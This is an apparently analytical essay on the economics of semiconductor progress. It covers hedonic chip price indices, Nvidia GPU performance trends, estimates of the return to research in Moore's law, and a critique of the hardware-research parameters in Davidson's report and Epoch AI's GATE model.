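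The cost per chip also depends on how many chips a company sells. Intel could spread the cost of a set of masks over an enormous number of processors, while smaller customers of contract manufacturers complained around 2012 that transistors were no longer getting cheaper. Nvidia and AMD skipped a generation and waited five years for the next one. The same technology can therefore be progress for one firm but not for another.

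### What buyers paid

Prices are easier to observe than costs, but a new processor differs from the one it replaces in many ways. Flamm therefore used a hedonic price index, which estimates how the price of a processor with fixed characteristics changes over time. He collected Intel's list prices for desktop processors from 1996 to 2014. For each of the 162 pairs of consecutive price lists, he regressed price on clock speed, number of cores, memory, power consumption and other features. He treated any fall in price that these features didn't explain as a pure price change, and chained these changes together to form the index.

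The results show that improvement slowed sharply. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 71.5% a year from September 1998 to December 2001, by 35.4% a year from 2006 to 2009, and by only 3.5% a year from November 2010 to July 2014. The decline in the official American price index for microprocessors slowed in a similar way before its publication ended in 2015.

Another published study found that Intel's quality-adjusted prices had kept falling at their old pace. Flamm argues that it found this because its regression left out characteristics that affect the cost of making a chip. He illustrates this problem with ten million simulated processor sales, in which the true price of a given processor fell by $10. A regression that included speed but omitted the other features estimated a fall of $75. This makes his explanation plausible, but a simulation with invented prices cannot show how large the error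 was in the other study.

Prices are also an imperfect measure of technology because they include the seller's profit margin. AMD competed hard with Intel in the early 2000s but lost its place at the top of the market in 2006. Flamm accepts that slower innovation, higher margins or both could explain why prices stopped falling. Memory chips are a useful check because several companies sell nearly identical products. South Korea's export prices for the main type of computer memory fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016. But by 2011 three producers had 80% to 90% of that market, so this check is less reliable than it would have been in the 1990s.

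### Dennard scaling and the end of free speed

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster. Under Dennard scaling, a 30% shorter transistor switched with 30% less delay, which allowed a clock rate about 40% higher, and it used half the power. Twice as many fit in the same area, so power per area stayed constant, and chips got faster each generation without running hotter.

This stopped around 2004. Power no longer fell in proportion to size, and processors at higher clock rates produced more heat than cheap cooling could remove. Manufacturers began putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only if a program can split its work between them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

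Flamm measured the effect with standard test programs on Intel desktop processors. On tests of whole-number arithmetic, performance improved by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, by about a third each year from 2000 to 2004, and by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Transistor counts kept rising throughout, so each doubling brought users a smaller performance gain.

### Progress in Nvidia's data-centre chips

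Some programs, including those that train AI models, split up almost perfectly. They run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centres between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each characteristic. Peak calculation speed rose by 62.3% a year with 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI, and by 51.4% with 32-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, grew by only 22.6% a year, so programs that move a lot of data gained far less.

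Part of the increase in speed came with higher prices and power use. Launch prices rose by 14.8% a year, while 16-bit speed per dollar rose by 40.8% a year. The most powerful model of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, and that of 2025 at 1,100 watts.

Another part came from steps that the industry can hardly repeat. Early GPUs handled 16-bit calculations no faster than 32-bit ones. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and circuits for multiplying matrices in 2017, which together raised speed about tenfold. Among the top models, 16-bit speed grew at a continuous rate of 52% a year over the whole period. Removing a single factor of ten lowers that to about 40%. Nvidia's favourite figure is higher. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, is a thousandfold gain in eight years, but it compares 16-bit calculations in 2016 with 4-bit ones in 2024.

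Estimates for GPUs also depend on which chips a study includes. Epoch AI, which looked at 170 devices from several makers and counted the matrix circuits separately, found that 32-bit speed grew by 28% a year, little more than half the rate for Nvidia's data-centre chips. Per dollar, however, the two studies almost agree, at 30% and 31%, because buyers paid more for faster chips. A third analysis, by Baily and colleagues, found that the price of a unit of 32-bit speed fell by 24% a year, equivalent to a 32% rise in speed per dollar. The agreement is encouraging, although Nvidia publishes no official prices for many of its top models, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their GPUs from the calculation.

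### One rate of effort, many values of r

Holding the growth of effort at 6.8% a year and changing only the output shows how much the choice of output measure affects the return to research. The yearly percentages must first be converted to continuous rates, like the 35% for transistor counts. A 40.8% yearly rise in 16-bit speed per dollar is a continuous rate of ln 1.408, or 34.2%. Dividing by 6.8% gives an r of 5.0.

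| Output | Period | Continuous growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 35% | 5.1 |
| Transistors per dollar of cost, Intel's 2012 version | 2004–2012 | 27% | 3.9 |
| Transistors per dollar of cost, Intel's 2015 version | 2004–2012 | 16% | 2.4 |
| Density, TSMC | 2018–2022 | 15% | 2.2 |
| 16-bit speed, Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 48% | 7.1 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar, Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 34% | 5.0 |
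| 32-bit speed per dollar, Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 27% | 4.0 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, Nvidia GPUs | 2007–2025 | 7.5% | 1.1 |

The values run from about 1 to 7, a wider range than Bloom and colleagues got by changing which firms they counted. Even their check using industry productivity, which gave about 3, falls between 1 and 7.

Using short periods widens the range further. Flamm's index of Intel prices fell at a continuous rate of about 48% a year from 1998 to 2014, which would give an r of 7. Its first three years alone would give more than 18 and its last three and a half only 0.5, so the index was not on a steady path.

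The calculation also assumes that the research behind every output grew at the same rate, which is unlikely. If the effort behind GPUs grew by 11% a year, as TSMC's seems to have, r drops from 5.0 to 3.1 for 16-bit speed per dollar and from 4.0 to 2.5 for 32-bit speed per dollar. Forecasts of how much computing a dollar will buy should start from the per-dollar figures. For these, uncertainty about research effort now matters more than disagreement between studies of the chips.

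## How much progress the added researchers account for

The contribution of the added researchers is easier to estimate than the return to research, r, which runs from about 1 to 7 depending on which output it describes. That contribution is the share of the doublings by 2014 that would have been lost if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. On a steady path, the share depends only on how much effort grew and on λ, so the uncertainty in r doesn't affect it. With the baseline figures of Bloom and colleagues, the share is about half. This estimate is a new calculation from their data, and it relies on several assumptions that could move it up or down.

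### Progress with constant effort

In the idea production function, the growth rate of A is α × S^λ × A^(−β). Suppose S stays at its 1971 level. Call the 1971 level of technology A0 and its growth rate in that year g0. Since α × S^λ no longer changes, only the rise in A can alter the growth rate:

growth rate of A = g0 × (A/A0)^(−β)

The growth rate of (A/A0)^β is β times the growth rate of A. Multiplying it by the level of (A/A0)^β gives the yearly increase, and the powers of A cancel. So (A/A0)^β rises by the same amount, β × g0, every year. After T years:

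(A/A0)^β = 1 + β × g0 × T

By then, the growth rate has fallen to g0 divided by the right-hand side.

Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, derived the same formula for economies with a constant population. They objected to treating all growth slower than exponential as stagnation. In their formula, the growth rate tends to zero, but the level grows without limit. Technology advances by the same amount each year if β is 1, and by a rising amount if β is below 1. Chips have a β of about 0.2, well below 1, so a constant number of researchers would have added more transistors each year than the year before, even as the percentage gain shrank.

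The formula still contains β, which nobody observes directly. On a steady path, however, β × g0 equals λ times the growth rate of effort. Over T years, the growth rate of effort multiplied by T is the natural logarithm of the effort multiple, the factor by which effort rose. So β × g0 × T can be replaced with:

x = λ × ln(effort multiple)

The actual industry's progress, measured as the logarithm of A/A0, was g0 × T, which equals x/β. With constant effort it would have been ln(1 + x)/β. Dividing the second by the first removes β, and the share of progress lost is:

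1 − ln(1 + x)/x

The choice of output therefore matters less here than it did for r. For example, counting transistors along one side of a chip halves the number of doublings on both the actual path and the constant-effort path, so the share stays the same. A different output changes the share only if its growth was unsteady or the research behind it grew at a different rate.

### Ten doublings instead of 21.5

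In the baseline, effort rose 18-fold over 43 years. With λ = 1, x is ln 18, or 2.89. Then ln(1 + x) is 1.36, and dividing that by x gives 0.47. Constant effort would therefore have produced 47% of the actual progress, and growth in effort accounts for the other 53%.

If research effort had stayed constant, the transistor count would have doubled about 10 times instead of 21.5, rising roughly 1,100-fold instead of 3 million-fold. Nearly four of the ten doublings would have come in the first ten years, but only one and a half in the ten years after 2001. By 2014 the count would have been growing by about 9% a year and doubling every 7.8 years.

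A more intuitive argument gives the same result. When λ is 1, progress depends only on the total amount of research done, whether many people do it quickly or a few do it slowly. An industry with constant effort would have done 43 years of research at the 1971 level by 2014. The real industry, whose effort grew by 6.7% a year, did the equivalent of 253 such years. It had completed the first 43 by early 1991, when chip density had doubled ten times. Without growth in effort, then, chips in 2014 would have been about as dense as real chips were in 1991, and the industry would not have reached the actual 2014 density until about 2224.

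The next table shows the same calculation for other effort multiples and values of λ. The multiples of 8, 26 and 347 are Bloom and colleagues' alternative estimates, and the multiple of 4 comes from accepting Guzey and colleagues' first two objections. Every row is based on transistor counts doubling every two years.

| Case | Effort multiple | λ | Doublings with constant effort | Doubling time in 2014 | Share of doublings owed to growth in effort |
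|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | 1 | 10.1 | 7.8 years | 53% |
| First two objections of Guzey and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 13.5 | 4.8 years | 37% |
| Narrow measure | 8 | 1 | 11.6 | 6.2 years | 46% |
| Broad measure, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 26 | 1 | 9.6 | 8.5 years | 56% |
| Intel only | 347 | 1 | 7.1 | 13.7 years | 67% |
| Baseline with some duplication | 18 | 0.75 | 11.4 | 6.3 years | 47% |
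| Baseline with heavy duplication | 18 | 0.5 | 13.3 | 4.9 years | 38% |

The share changes slowly with the effort multiple because the calculation takes the multiple's logarithm and later takes a second logarithm. The 78-fold rise in the January 2017 draft would have given a share of 61%, only eight percentage points more than the revised figure of 18-fold gives.

The last two rows show the effect of duplication. If researchers often repeat each other's work, the ones added after 1971 contributed less. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share by 15 points, more than switching from the baseline to the narrow measure does.

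### Half, nearly all or all

The 53% is a share of the doublings. The same calculation gives a much larger share, 99.96%, when applied to the number of transistors. With constant research effort, a chip that had 1,000 transistors in 1971 would have had about 1.1 million in 2014. The actual number was about 3 billion, some 2,700 times as many.

That is a fair description of what users would have lost, but it can't be used to divide the credit. If the growth in effort had contributed its 11 or so doublings and the original level of effort had contributed none, the chip would have had 2.7 million transistors, and 99.9% of the real total would again be missing. By this measure, each contribution accounts for nearly all the transistors, and together they account for almost 200%. This happens because the contributions multiply, so only their logarithms, measured here in doublings, add up to the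 whole.

The claim that growth in research effort explains all growth is about the very long run. If effort stayed constant, the growth rate would tend to zero, so the share of doublings due to added researchers rises with the length of the period. On the baseline path, that share was 24% after ten years and 37% after twenty. It would reach 88% after 430 years, but effort would by then have had to grow more than three-trillion-fold. Bloom and colleagues call the need for ever more research a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

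Jones draws a similar distinction for the American economy. In his model, only population growth can sustain economic growth forever, but he attributes only about 20% of the growth in income per person since 1950 to it. Most of the rest came from more schooling, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people in research. None of these can rise without limit, but they can raise growth for decades. Jones (2023) repeats this argument and concludes that American growth could slow as these temporary contributions fade.

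If the industry had suddenly cut its research effort in 2014 to the 1971 level, it would have kept the density it had already achieved, but its rate of progress would have fallen by a factor of 18, to one doubling every 36 years. That is much slower than the 7.8 years in the constant-effort case, even with the same number of researchers, because the next improvement is harder to find after 21.5 doublings than after ten.

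### Why growth accounting gives researchers all the credit

Multiplying the return to research (r) by the growth of effort is a common shortcut, but it can't show how much of the growth in transistor count the added researchers account for. The calculation is circular, because r is itself the growth rate of the transistor count divided by the growth of effort. For chips, r is 35% ÷ 6.8%, or 5.1, so multiplying it by 6.8% gives back the entire 35% a year. If effort had grown by only 1% a year, r would have been 35 and the product would still have been 35%, even if research had no effect.

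In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), John Fernald and Charles Jones apply this method to the American economy. The stock of ideas in their accounts grew by 1.61% a year and research by 4.2%, so they set the return to 0.38, which is 1.61 divided by 4.2. The method is useful for splitting the contribution of research into parts, such as population growth and the rising share of workers who do research. It can't test whether research was responsible for the 1.61%, because the return was chosen to produce that figure.

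Jones acknowledges a related problem in his later accounts, where he has to work out both the return and the growth of research intensity from one number, the growth owed to ideas. He assumes a return of one third and labour force growth of 1% a year, which together explain about a third of a percentage point of growth. He assigns the other two thirds of a point to the rising share of people in research, which leaves nothing for the ideas that a constant number of researchers would have found.

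The shortcut omits those ideas because it treats the level of technology as proportional to S^r. Under that rule, constant effort would have meant no progress after 1971, instead of ten doublings. The rule holds on a steady path, where technology and effort grow together. But if effort stops growing, technology leaves that path and, under the idea production function, keeps improving for a long time. Jones calculates that with a β of 0.2, a growth rate that starts at 4% takes 112 years to fall halfway to a steady rate of 1%. The shortcut omits this period, when all the progress in chips under constant effort would occur.

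### Assumptions behind the 53%

The figure of 53% assumes that effort rose by the same percentage every year. Given steady progress and λ = 1, this amounts to assuming a constant β. If effort had instead grown by an equal number of researchers each year, most of the proportional increase would have come early. By 1983, after only six doublings, the industry would have done as much research as in 43 years at the 1971 level, and growth in effort would account for 71% of the total. If most of the proportional increase came late, the share would be below 53%. There is no general reason to expect a constant β. In the data that Bloom and colleagues collected on cancer, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, which suggests that improvements can become easier to find before they become harder.

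The calculation also assumes a growth rate of 35% in 1971. In Moore's own figures, the number of components doubled every year until about 1975, which is twice that rate. If growth started at this faster rate and slowed gradually, with the same total progress by 2014 and the same path of effort, the β that fits is about 0.26. Constant effort would then have produced about 12 doublings, and the added researchers' share of the progress would be 44%. A faster start means the researchers of 1971 were more productive than the baseline assumes, so they could have achieved more by themselves.

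In this equation, only research effort improves research. Erdil and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind can miss discoveries in neighbouring fields and improvements in scientific equipment. If these advances would have happened even without the chip industry hiring more people, a research workforce kept at its 1971 size would have benefited from them too. That would add to the ten doublings and reduce the 53%.

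The most basic assumption is the value of λ, which sets how strongly research effort affects the rate of progress. A steady historical record isn't enough to determine λ. For example, a λ of 0.1 with a β of about 0.02 fits the record as well as the baseline does, but the added researchers would then account for only 12% of the doublings.

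## Statistical estimates of the return to hardware research

The researchers added after 1971 may account for about half of the doublings or for far fewer, depending on λ, which the calculations so far have assumed. Researchers use statistical methods to try to estimate λ and β, or at least their ratio r, from the historical record. For chips, they have obtained values of r around 5, but λ remains unmeasured, and the λ in Epoch AI's own model of hardware progress comes from a chess program.

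### Dividing one growth rate by the other

The simplest estimate is the ratio of growth rates. For transistor counts, this is 0.35 ÷ 0.068, or about 5.1. The calculation does not account for random variation, so it gives no margin of error.

The method assumes that research effort grows at a constant rate, so lags between research and its results don't affect the estimate. If a research result takes five years to reach a chip, today's progress depends on the effort of five years ago, but effort was growing at the same rate then, so the ratio doesn't change. If the growth rate changes, the lag matters, because the calculation then compares today's progress with research that hasn't reached chips yet.

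Erdil and colleagues tested the method on Stockfish, a free chess program that its developers improve in public. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year, and the number of test games its developers ran grew by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. A more careful estimate from the same data gives about 0.8, so the simple ratio was too high by a factor of three.

The error for chips is probably smaller, since both series are much smoother. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio works well if effort never falls and λ is large. Chip research roughly meets the first condition, but nobody knows whether it meets the second.

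### Regression on a nearly straight line

An average discards the yearly ups and downs, which are the only part of the record that could separate λ from β. Regression uses them. It takes the logarithmic form of the idea production function and adds an error for each year:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln α + λ × ln S − β × ln A + error

The method then finds the values of α, λ and β that minimize the squared errors. It assumes that luck multiplies the growth rate, so a good year might bring 20% more progress than expected, and that luck is unrelated to the level of effort. Effort should also vary little within each period. Earlier research enters only through A, the level already reached, so the method needs no estimate of how much research came before the data begin. The equation has no lag unless the analyst replaces S with the effort of an earlier year.

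Regression also requires the technology to improve in every period, because zero growth has no logarithm. Erdil and colleagues therefore could not use it on American productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983. Chips have a milder form of this problem, since the highest transistor count stays the same until someone launches a chip with more transistors. Using longer periods avoids the zeros but leaves fewer observations.

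The chip series of Bloom and colleagues cannot be used to estimate the return to research, because they assumed a growth rate of 35% in every year. The left-hand side of the equation is therefore constant, and setting both λ and β to 0 fits it perfectly. A regression on their series would give an estimated effect of zero for research, whatever the true effect.

Measured growth rates would help, but less than one might expect. The regression has to separate the effect of higher effort on growth from the effect of a higher level of technology, which is impossible if the two always rise together. Erdil and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if ln A and ln S have a correlation of ρ, n observations count as only n × (1 − ρ²) for estimating λ and β separately.

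In the American productivity data that Bloom and colleagues used, the correlation between the two series is 0.974, so 67 yearly observations are about as informative as three from uncorrelated series. At the same correlation, 43 years of chip data would be equivalent to about two observations, and the margins of error on λ and β would be more than four times as wide as with uncorrelated series. For the 43 years to be equivalent to even ten observations, the correlation would have to be below 0.88, which is unlikely for two quantities that both rose almost without interruption. The correlation doesn't make the estimate of r imprecise in the same way, because r depends only on how fast the two series rise relative to each other.

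### Models in which progress is partly luck

The most demanding method builds the randomness into the equation of progress itself. As in the calculation for constant effort, it is easiest to work with the yearly rise in A^β:

yearly rise in A^β = β × α × S^λ

Research effort here works like the speed of a clock. If effort is high, the technology covers in one year the ground that it would otherwise cover in several. Erdil and colleagues carry this idea over to luck. In one of their models, X stands for expected growth, α × S^λ × A^(−β), and over a short time:

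growth = X × time + σ × √(X × time) × a random draw

The constant σ sets how much luck matters. The model uses a square root because good and bad luck partly cancel when there is more research, just as the average of many coin tosses varies less than the average of a few. The model allows negative progress, so it also works for productivity. Other versions allow sudden jumps. Modeling Stockfish requires one of these, because its efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

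Projects that run at the same time may have independent luck or shared luck, as when the late delivery of one machine holds up every team. Erdil and colleagues report that the choice between these two assumptions substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. Economic theory gives little guidance on which is right. The models also have no lag between research and its results, and they treat the level of technology at the start of each interval as given, so they leave out research done before the first observation.

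Maximum likelihood estimation fits such a model by choosing the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. To estimate the margin of error, Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data and measured how much the estimates varied.

For American productivity, the best fit was a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and a β of 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. (Roughly, the true value should lie within two standard errors of the estimate.) Six of the 100 repetitions gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, r was about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. The estimate of r is therefore fairly precise if we assume that more research speeds progress, but the data can't establish that it does. A formal test did not reject a λ of 0 (p = 0.13).

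The estimates for Stockfish were much more precise. The best fit was a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1, and the test rejected a λ of 0 with a p-value of 0.004. The main reason was that the amount of testing went up and down over the years instead of rising in step with the program's efficiency, so the data showed what happened when effort changed. The number of efficiency observations, 255, mattered less.

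Erdil and colleagues made no estimates for semiconductors or other hardware, but they say their criticism of the productivity estimate also applies to the other cases in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, including Moore's law. This seems right about what the data alone can show. It is a weaker reason to doubt that research matters for chips, because plenty of other evidence links chips to the work of the engineers who design them. The link between measured R&D and productivity is much less direct for the economy as a whole.

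### What a single growth rate can tell

Where records are too sparse for these methods, Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a range of plausible values, called a prior, and narrows it using the data. Their prior for λ and β was deliberately vague, with a median of 1 for each. It gave r a 90% probability of lying between about 0.03 and 37.

One of Erdil and colleagues' examples resembles Moore's law. The efficiency of SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true, doubled about every two years from 1997 to 2018. They based that figure on a study that found software progress in the field to be at least as large as hardware progress, and they assumed that the hardware followed Moore's law. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 4.2. The Bayesian estimate of r has a median of 3.5 and a 90% interval from 1.3 to 6.9. The interval for λ runs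 from 0.4 to 11.

This is a fair indication of how well the same method could work for chips if we knew only the two average growth rates. A longer record would narrow the interval for r somewhat, but the interval for λ would stay very wide.

Even a good fit may mislead if effort responds to progress. Firms may spend more on research when a field looks promising, and the estimate would then overstate the effect of the spending. The usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes research effort but affects progress in no other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for Stockfish but found none they trusted. A time series also can't separate the effect of research from that of other trends that rise alongside it.

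### Davidson's estimate for GPUs

The estimate of r for hardware that later models use comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured output as the price-performance of GPUs from 2006 to 2022, in calculations per dollar, and input as cumulative spending on hardware R&D, adjusted for inflation. His central estimate is that price-performance doubled 5.2 times for each doubling of cumulative spending, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1.

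This is again a ratio of growth rates. According to the full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, price-performance had recently grown by about 25% a year and hardware investment by about 5%. Davidson calls the numbers in that part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

Using cumulative spending amounts to an assumption about λ. Suppose that A is proportional to C^r, where C is all the research done so far. The growth rate of A is then r times the growth rate of C, which is r × S/C. Since C is proportional to A^(1/r), the growth rate of A is proportional to S × A^(−1/r). That is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 1/r. An r of 5.2 therefore corresponds to a β of 0.19, the same as in the baseline of Bloom and colleagues. (Davidson's full model can also allow for duplicated work.)

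A cumulative measure responds slowly when spending changes. In an example from Open Philanthropy, growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%. Cumulative spending then takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%, because older research still makes up most of the total. Davidson's model adds a delay between research and new chips, because a new design may need a new or upgraded factory.

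It also requires an estimate of the research done before the data begin. With the series from Bloom and colleagues, r is 5.2 if effort grew at the same rate before 1971 as after, which makes the stock of research in 1971 equal to about 15 years of work at that year's level. Halving that stock means that cumulative research grew 35-fold by 2014 and lowers r to 4.2, while doubling it means 9.5-fold growth and raises r to 6.6. Nobody observed the stock, so r is uncertain over a range almost as wide as Davidson's.

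The estimates of 5.1 and 5.2 agree partly by luck and should not be treated as two measurements of the same thing. Bloom and colleagues divided 35% by 6.8%, while Davidson divided roughly 25% by 5%, so both of Davidson's growth rates are lower by about the same proportion. The 25% is well supported, since other studies of GPUs found similar growth in 32-bit speed per dollar, but the 5% growth in effort is more doubtful. If effort had grown at the 6.8% used by Bloom and colleagues, r for price-performance would be 3.7. At the 11% that TSMC's accounts suggest for one large firm, it would be 2.3. With output growth fixed at 25%, Davidson's whole range for r corresponds to effort growing between 3.5% and 5.8% a year, which excludes both rates.

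Inflation-adjusted spending also differs from effective researchers because skilled wages usually rise faster than prices. If they rose one percentage point faster, Davidson's 5% growth in real spending would be 4% growth in effective researchers, and r would rise to about 6. The two corrections work in opposite directions, and the published range doesn't show which is larger.

### Why GATE uses both 0.4 and 0.14

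One part of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, describes how spending on hardware R&D raises the number of calculations per dollar. It uses the same idea production function as above, but writes φ_H for β. Since the most reliable estimates are only of the ratio r, *GATE* uses Davidson's value of 5.2 for it and takes λ from elsewhere.

*GATE* takes its λ of about 0.4 from Erdil and colleagues' estimate for Stockfish, on the grounds that the Stockfish data were by far the best available. Dividing 0.4 by 5.2 gives a β of 0.077. *GATE* describes the 0.4 as the return to human labour, but the Stockfish data measure effort by the number of tests that computers completed each day, not the number of people working on the program. The 0.4 therefore measures how much running more experiments speeds up a chess program, and there is no particular reason why the same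 number should hold for engineers who develop chips.

*GATE* then uses a different λ in the equation itself, because the input there is money, starting at $100 billion a year. It assumes that a 1% rise in spending increases research labour by only 0.35%. Multiplying the return to labour, 0.4, by 0.35 gives a return to spending of 0.14.

There is a case for a lower return to dollars. Erdil and colleagues point out that when an industry already spends heavily on research, doubling the budget may push up prices and buy less than twice as much research. If chip firms doubled their research budgets tomorrow, they would probably spend much of the extra money bidding for the same engineers.

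β is still calculated from a λ of 0.4, so the model uses an r of 0.14 ÷ 0.077, or 1.8, about a third of Davidson's 5.2. The calculation would be consistent if 5.2 were the return to labour, but Davidson estimated it from spending. With a λ of 0.14, β would have to be 0.027 to give an r of 5.2.

The difference appears gradually because *GATE* chooses the constant α so that price-performance initially grows by 27.5% a year, whatever the exponents. If spending grows by 5% a year, an r of 5.2 would keep price-performance growth close to 27.5%. With an r of 1.8, it falls towards 9% over several decades, even before the physical limits that *GATE* also includes. A forecast made with these parameters therefore predicts less progress from research than the estimate *GATE* cites would imply.

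*GATE* lets users set λ anywhere from 0.0625 to 1 and β from 0.01 to 1. If they choose the two independently, r can be anything from about 0.06 to 100, so the permitted values barely constrain r.

### Splitting research input by cost share

A chip laboratory needs engineers, but also machines, test wafers and computing time. One way to combine such inputs is to weight each by its share of the cost. With labour L, computing K and a labour share s, research input is:

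S = L^s × K^(1−s)

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) weight labour and computing by their shares of the research budget, though they study research on algorithms rather than chips. The reasoning is that a firm that spends its money well will get the same amount of research from the last dollar it spends on each input, since otherwise it could gain by moving money from one to the other. If wages make up 60% of the budget and computing 40%, 1% more labour raises research input by 0.6%, and 1% more computing raises it by 0.4%.

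For chips, the rule would give labour a small weight. If TSMC's R&D employees earned around $100,000 each in 2019, labour made up 22% of the company's research spending. Doubling the number of engineers without buying anything else for them would then increase research input by about a sixth. The 22% figure is a guess, since it uses an American wage for a Taiwanese firm.

The rule also depends on firms choosing their mix of inputs well, and on the shares staying the same when the mix changes. That is reasonable for small changes but may not be for large ones, because a thousand extra engineers waiting for the same printing machine may add very little.

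Cost shares do not justify *GATE*'s reduction of λ from 0.4 to 0.14. If a firm raises its whole budget by 1% and prices don't change, it can buy 1% more of everything, so research input rises by 1%. The weight on labour matters only if labour grows and the other inputs don't. A smaller return to the whole budget would need a different justification, such as rising prices for engineers and equipment.

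### The same r with different responses

Pairs of λ and β with the same r fit steady growth equally well but imply different results when research effort departs from its trend. The table compares three pairs with an r of 5.2. The last pair combines *GATE*'s λ for dollars with the β that gives the same r. In the two columns about doubling, research effort doubles overnight and then keeps growing at its old rate.

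| λ | β | Growth rate just after effort doubles | Gain in transistor count after ten years | Time for growth to halve if effort stops growing | Share of doublings from 1971 to 2014 owed to growth in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 70% | 8 times | 15 years | 53% |
| 0.4 | 0.077 | 46% | 2.6 times | 37 years | 34% |
| 0.14 | 0.027 | 39% | 1.4 times | 106 years | 16% |

In the very long run, doubling effort raises the transistor count about 37-fold in all three cases, but with a λ of 0.14 most of that gain would take centuries.

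The last column falls from 53% to 16%, so taking r from Davidson without specifying λ does not settle how much the added researchers contributed.

Estimating λ would require a period in which research effort moved sharply away from its trend, but effort has followed a mostly smooth path since 1971. The first years after such a change would be the most informative, because the growth rates in the three cases differ most then.

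## Other causes that fit the same curves

The calculations and estimates so far assume that only research effort and the level of technology already reached affect the pace of chip progress. But the number of chips produced, the industry's revenue, the cost of its factories and the speed of its engineers' computers also grew between 1971 and 2014. Anything that grows exponentially is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and with the right exponent it will match the transistor count. When several causes fit the same data, economists call it an identification problem. More years of equally smooth data don't help to tell the causes apart.

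### Adding an independent trend

Suppose that chip research became more productive every year for reasons that had nothing to do with the industry's own research effort, such as discoveries in physics. The simplest way to represent this is a factor that grows at a constant rate μ (mu):

growth rate of A = α × e^(μt) × S^λ × A^(−β)

The condition for a steady path then gains a term:

β × g_A = λ × g_S + μ

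The historical data give g_A, about 35% a year, and g_S, about 6.8%. Even with λ set to 1, that leaves one equation with two unknowns, β and μ. A strong outside trend therefore fits the history as well as no trend does, if progress also got harder at a faster rate.

The trend changes what a constant number of researchers could have achieved. If S stays at its 1971 level, (A/A0)^β no longer rises by the same amount each year. The yearly rise itself grows at the rate μ, so after T years:

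(A/A0)^β = 1 + β × g0 × (e^(μT) − 1)/μ

With a μ of 7%, roughly the rate at which research effort grew, β × g0 is 0.137 and the right-hand side reaches 38.8 after 43 years. Its logarithm is 3.66, compared with 5.90 on the actual path. Constant effort would therefore have produced 62% of the doublings, leaving 38% for the added researchers, down from 53% in the base calculation. The table shows the same calculation for other trends, with λ at 1 throughout.

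| Trend μ | β | λ/β | Share of doublings owed to growth in effort | Growth rate in 2014 with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 5.1 | 53% | 9% |
| 3% | 0.28 | 3.6 | 46% | 13% |
| 7% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 38% | 18% |
| 14% | 0.60 | 1.7 | 28% | 23% |

The third column shows that the naive method, which gives 5.1 in every row, overstates the return to research when there is an outside trend.

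The last column matters more for the future. If research effort stays constant, growth falls towards zero without a trend, but with a trend of μ = 7% it settles at μ/β, or about 18% a year. The transistor count then doubles about every four years for as long as the trend lasts.

μ can also be negative. Guzey and colleagues' suggestion that bureaucracy halved each researcher's output amounts to a trend of −1.6% a year, and it would raise the added researchers' share to 57%. At the other extreme, a λ of 0 with a μ of 6.8% fits the record too, and then the added researchers contributed nothing.

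Whether a rival cause belongs in μ depends on how it would have changed if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. Physicists would mostly have kept making discoveries, but chip sales would not have grown as they did, because the chips would have been worse.

### Production experience

The best-known rival explanation is the experience curve. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given model of aeroplane falls as a power of the number built so far. With Z for cumulative production:

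cost = c0 × Z^(−b)

A b of 0.32 means that cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. People call that percentage the learning rate.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law with the simpler rule that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, which they called Moore's law even for products other than transistors. They used between 10 and 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, including transistors, beer and aluminium. For every possible starting year, they fitted the laws to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and measured the error. Wright's law forecast costs best, with the yearly rule close behind.

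Nagy and colleagues explain the near tie with a point the economist Devendra Sahal had made earlier. If cumulative production Z grows at a constant rate h, Wright's law makes cost fall at the constant rate b × h, which is the yearly rule. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all their cases. A model that contained both time and production fitted past data well but produced large and erratic forecasting errors, so they dropped it. Time and production rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and regressions that try to separate λ from β have the same problem.

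A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Comparing the laws' forecasts is therefore unlikely to reveal what causes progress. Such comparisons also provide little evidence against research as a cause, because neither law includes a measure of it. Nagy and colleagues describe cumulative production as a stand-in for the effort people have invested.

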